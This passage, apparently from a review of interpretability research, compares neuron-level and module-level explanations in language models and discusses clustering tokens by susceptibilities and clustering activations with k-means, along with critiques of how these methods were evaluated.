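Arora and colleagues could also make the model name the state instead of its capital in most of the 50 questions by changing the strength of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group. An analysis of modules within this category might overlook the neuron if it is about equally active on every question about capitals, because it would then have little variation for other units to correlate with.

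Researchers at Goodfire defend single neurons more broadly. As Shilov and colleagues summarise it, Nick Cammarata's *Neural networks are already clean* (2026) proposes that much apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization across related patterns". If so, a neuron that seems to have several unrelated meanings may have generalised from one pattern to others like it. *Neurons as an interpretable basis* (2026) reports evidence of sparse computation by neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Curt Tigges and colleagues examined the small circuits around neurons to work out what the neurons do, and wrote short descriptions that predict when they are strongly active. For subtypes, weaker activations matter too, because a neuron might respond strongly to stories and weakly to letters.

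*DUNE* (2026) shows that one description isn't always enough for a neuron. It splits polysemantic neurons into "subunits" with more specific responses. One neuron in layer 16 of the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model responds to web styling and conversational prose, and another to passages about chemistry, biology and software. A third responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, even though its automatic description scored 0.93, the highest of the three, so a high score doesn't rule out mixed responses. These are three examples from a very small model, so they are weak evidence of how common such neurons are.

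The dispute is partly about what each level of description can explain. A circuit of 200 neurons is also a group, and Arora and colleagues say that researchers need principled ways to cluster neurons because a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. Both they and the researchers who build modules end up with groups, but they can disagree about how much the individual neurons matter. The "an" module explains the behaviour better as a group than any one of its neurons does, because most of them can partly replace each other. In the capitals circuit, a list of 257 neurons would not show the step from Dallas to Texas unless it recorded what the individual neurons do.

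To choose between the levels, a researcher can split a module's members at random into halves and compare how well each half separates stories from letters. If they do about equally well, the identity of the members probably matters little. If the result depends on one or two neurons, the researcher should study those neurons directly.

### Clustering tokens by how the model responds

Other researchers skip the grouping of units and cluster inputs directly. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, clustered 780,000 tokens, each with its preceding context, by their "susceptibilities" in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. A susceptibility measures how one part of the model, here an attention head, would respond if a particular token in a particular context became slightly more common in the training data. For token $y$ in context $x$ and head $C$, it is

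$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big]$$

Here $w$ is a set of weights sampled close to the trained ones, $\phi_C$ is a measurement specific to the head, $\ell_{xy}$ is the model's loss on the token, and $L$ is its average loss. The method assigns each token in context one number per head, so it uses the heads as its units but does not group them.

The researchers connected each token to those with the most similar numbers and looked for sets with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a set's connections that lead outside it. In the ring of five-node cliques described earlier, each clique has 10 internal connections and 2 external ones. Internal connections count twice because both ends are inside the clique, so its conductance is 2/22, or about 0.09. The algorithm removed each set it found and searched again, producing 510 clusters.

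Many of the clusters divide a single token by its function. The model responds differently to an asterisk that means multiplication than to one that marks italics, and to an opening bracket in a function than to one in a multiple-choice list. If each token is treated as a category, these are differences within a category, and the researchers found them without labels or modules. The clusters also remained more tightly connected than random sets when the researchers measured them with susceptibilities from larger models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. However, clustering the larger models from scratch produced only 241 to 358 clusters.

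Gordon and colleagues then checked whether SAE features captured the same patterns. They counted a feature as a match for a cluster if it was unusually active on that cluster's tokens and had low activity on tokens from randomly selected other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a matching feature.

The other 251 clusters are not necessarily patterns that single features miss. The SAEs came from Pythia-70M, a larger model than the one that produced the clusters, and the comparison used only layers 2 to 4. An SAE trained on the smaller model might contain some of the missing features. Each token also belongs to at most one cluster but usually activates several features, so two features that each cover half of a cluster might together describe it well without either one matching it. Absorption could also prevent a match by leaving gaps in the best feature. Gordon and colleagues warn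 against reading too much into the match rate.

### Clustering activations with k-means

An exploratory study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used an even simpler method. It recorded nearly 25 million residual-stream activations from layer 20 while the model processed 50,000 documents. It used k-means to group a sample of one million activations into 64 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster in two until there were 2,048.

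Some of the splits look like subtypes. One cluster of nouns split into physical nouns and abstract or social nouns, and the physical nouns split further into objects and spaces. The word "in" had separate clusters for uses after a verb, in medical texts and at the start of a sentence. But the cluster of verbs split without a clear difference in meaning, and forms such as "is" and "was" appeared on both sides. As with the writing modules, the algorithm would have made these splits whether or not the clusters had real parts.

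To test whether the clusters were coherent, the researcher showed a language model 20 excerpts from one cluster and 20 from different clusters, and asked which set belonged together. It chose correctly about 97% of the time, compared with about 79% for SAE features. But the comparison favoured the clusters because they had far more excerpts to choose from. With 64 clusters, the 20 excerpts closest to the centre came from about 161,000 candidates per cluster, while each SAE feature had about 39. The test therefore compared the most typical 0.01% of a cluster with about half of everything that activated a feature. Using the same share of candidates from each would have been fairer.

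The researcher also tested causal effects by replacing the last token's activation with one that pointed towards a cluster's centre. After "import java", this made the model continue as if the last word had been "org". The example shows that a cluster's centre can carry information that the model uses, but it does not test the finer divisions. A better test for the word "in" would move an activation from the medical cluster to the cluster for uses after a verb, and check whether this changes the continuation more than a move of the same size within the medical cluster.
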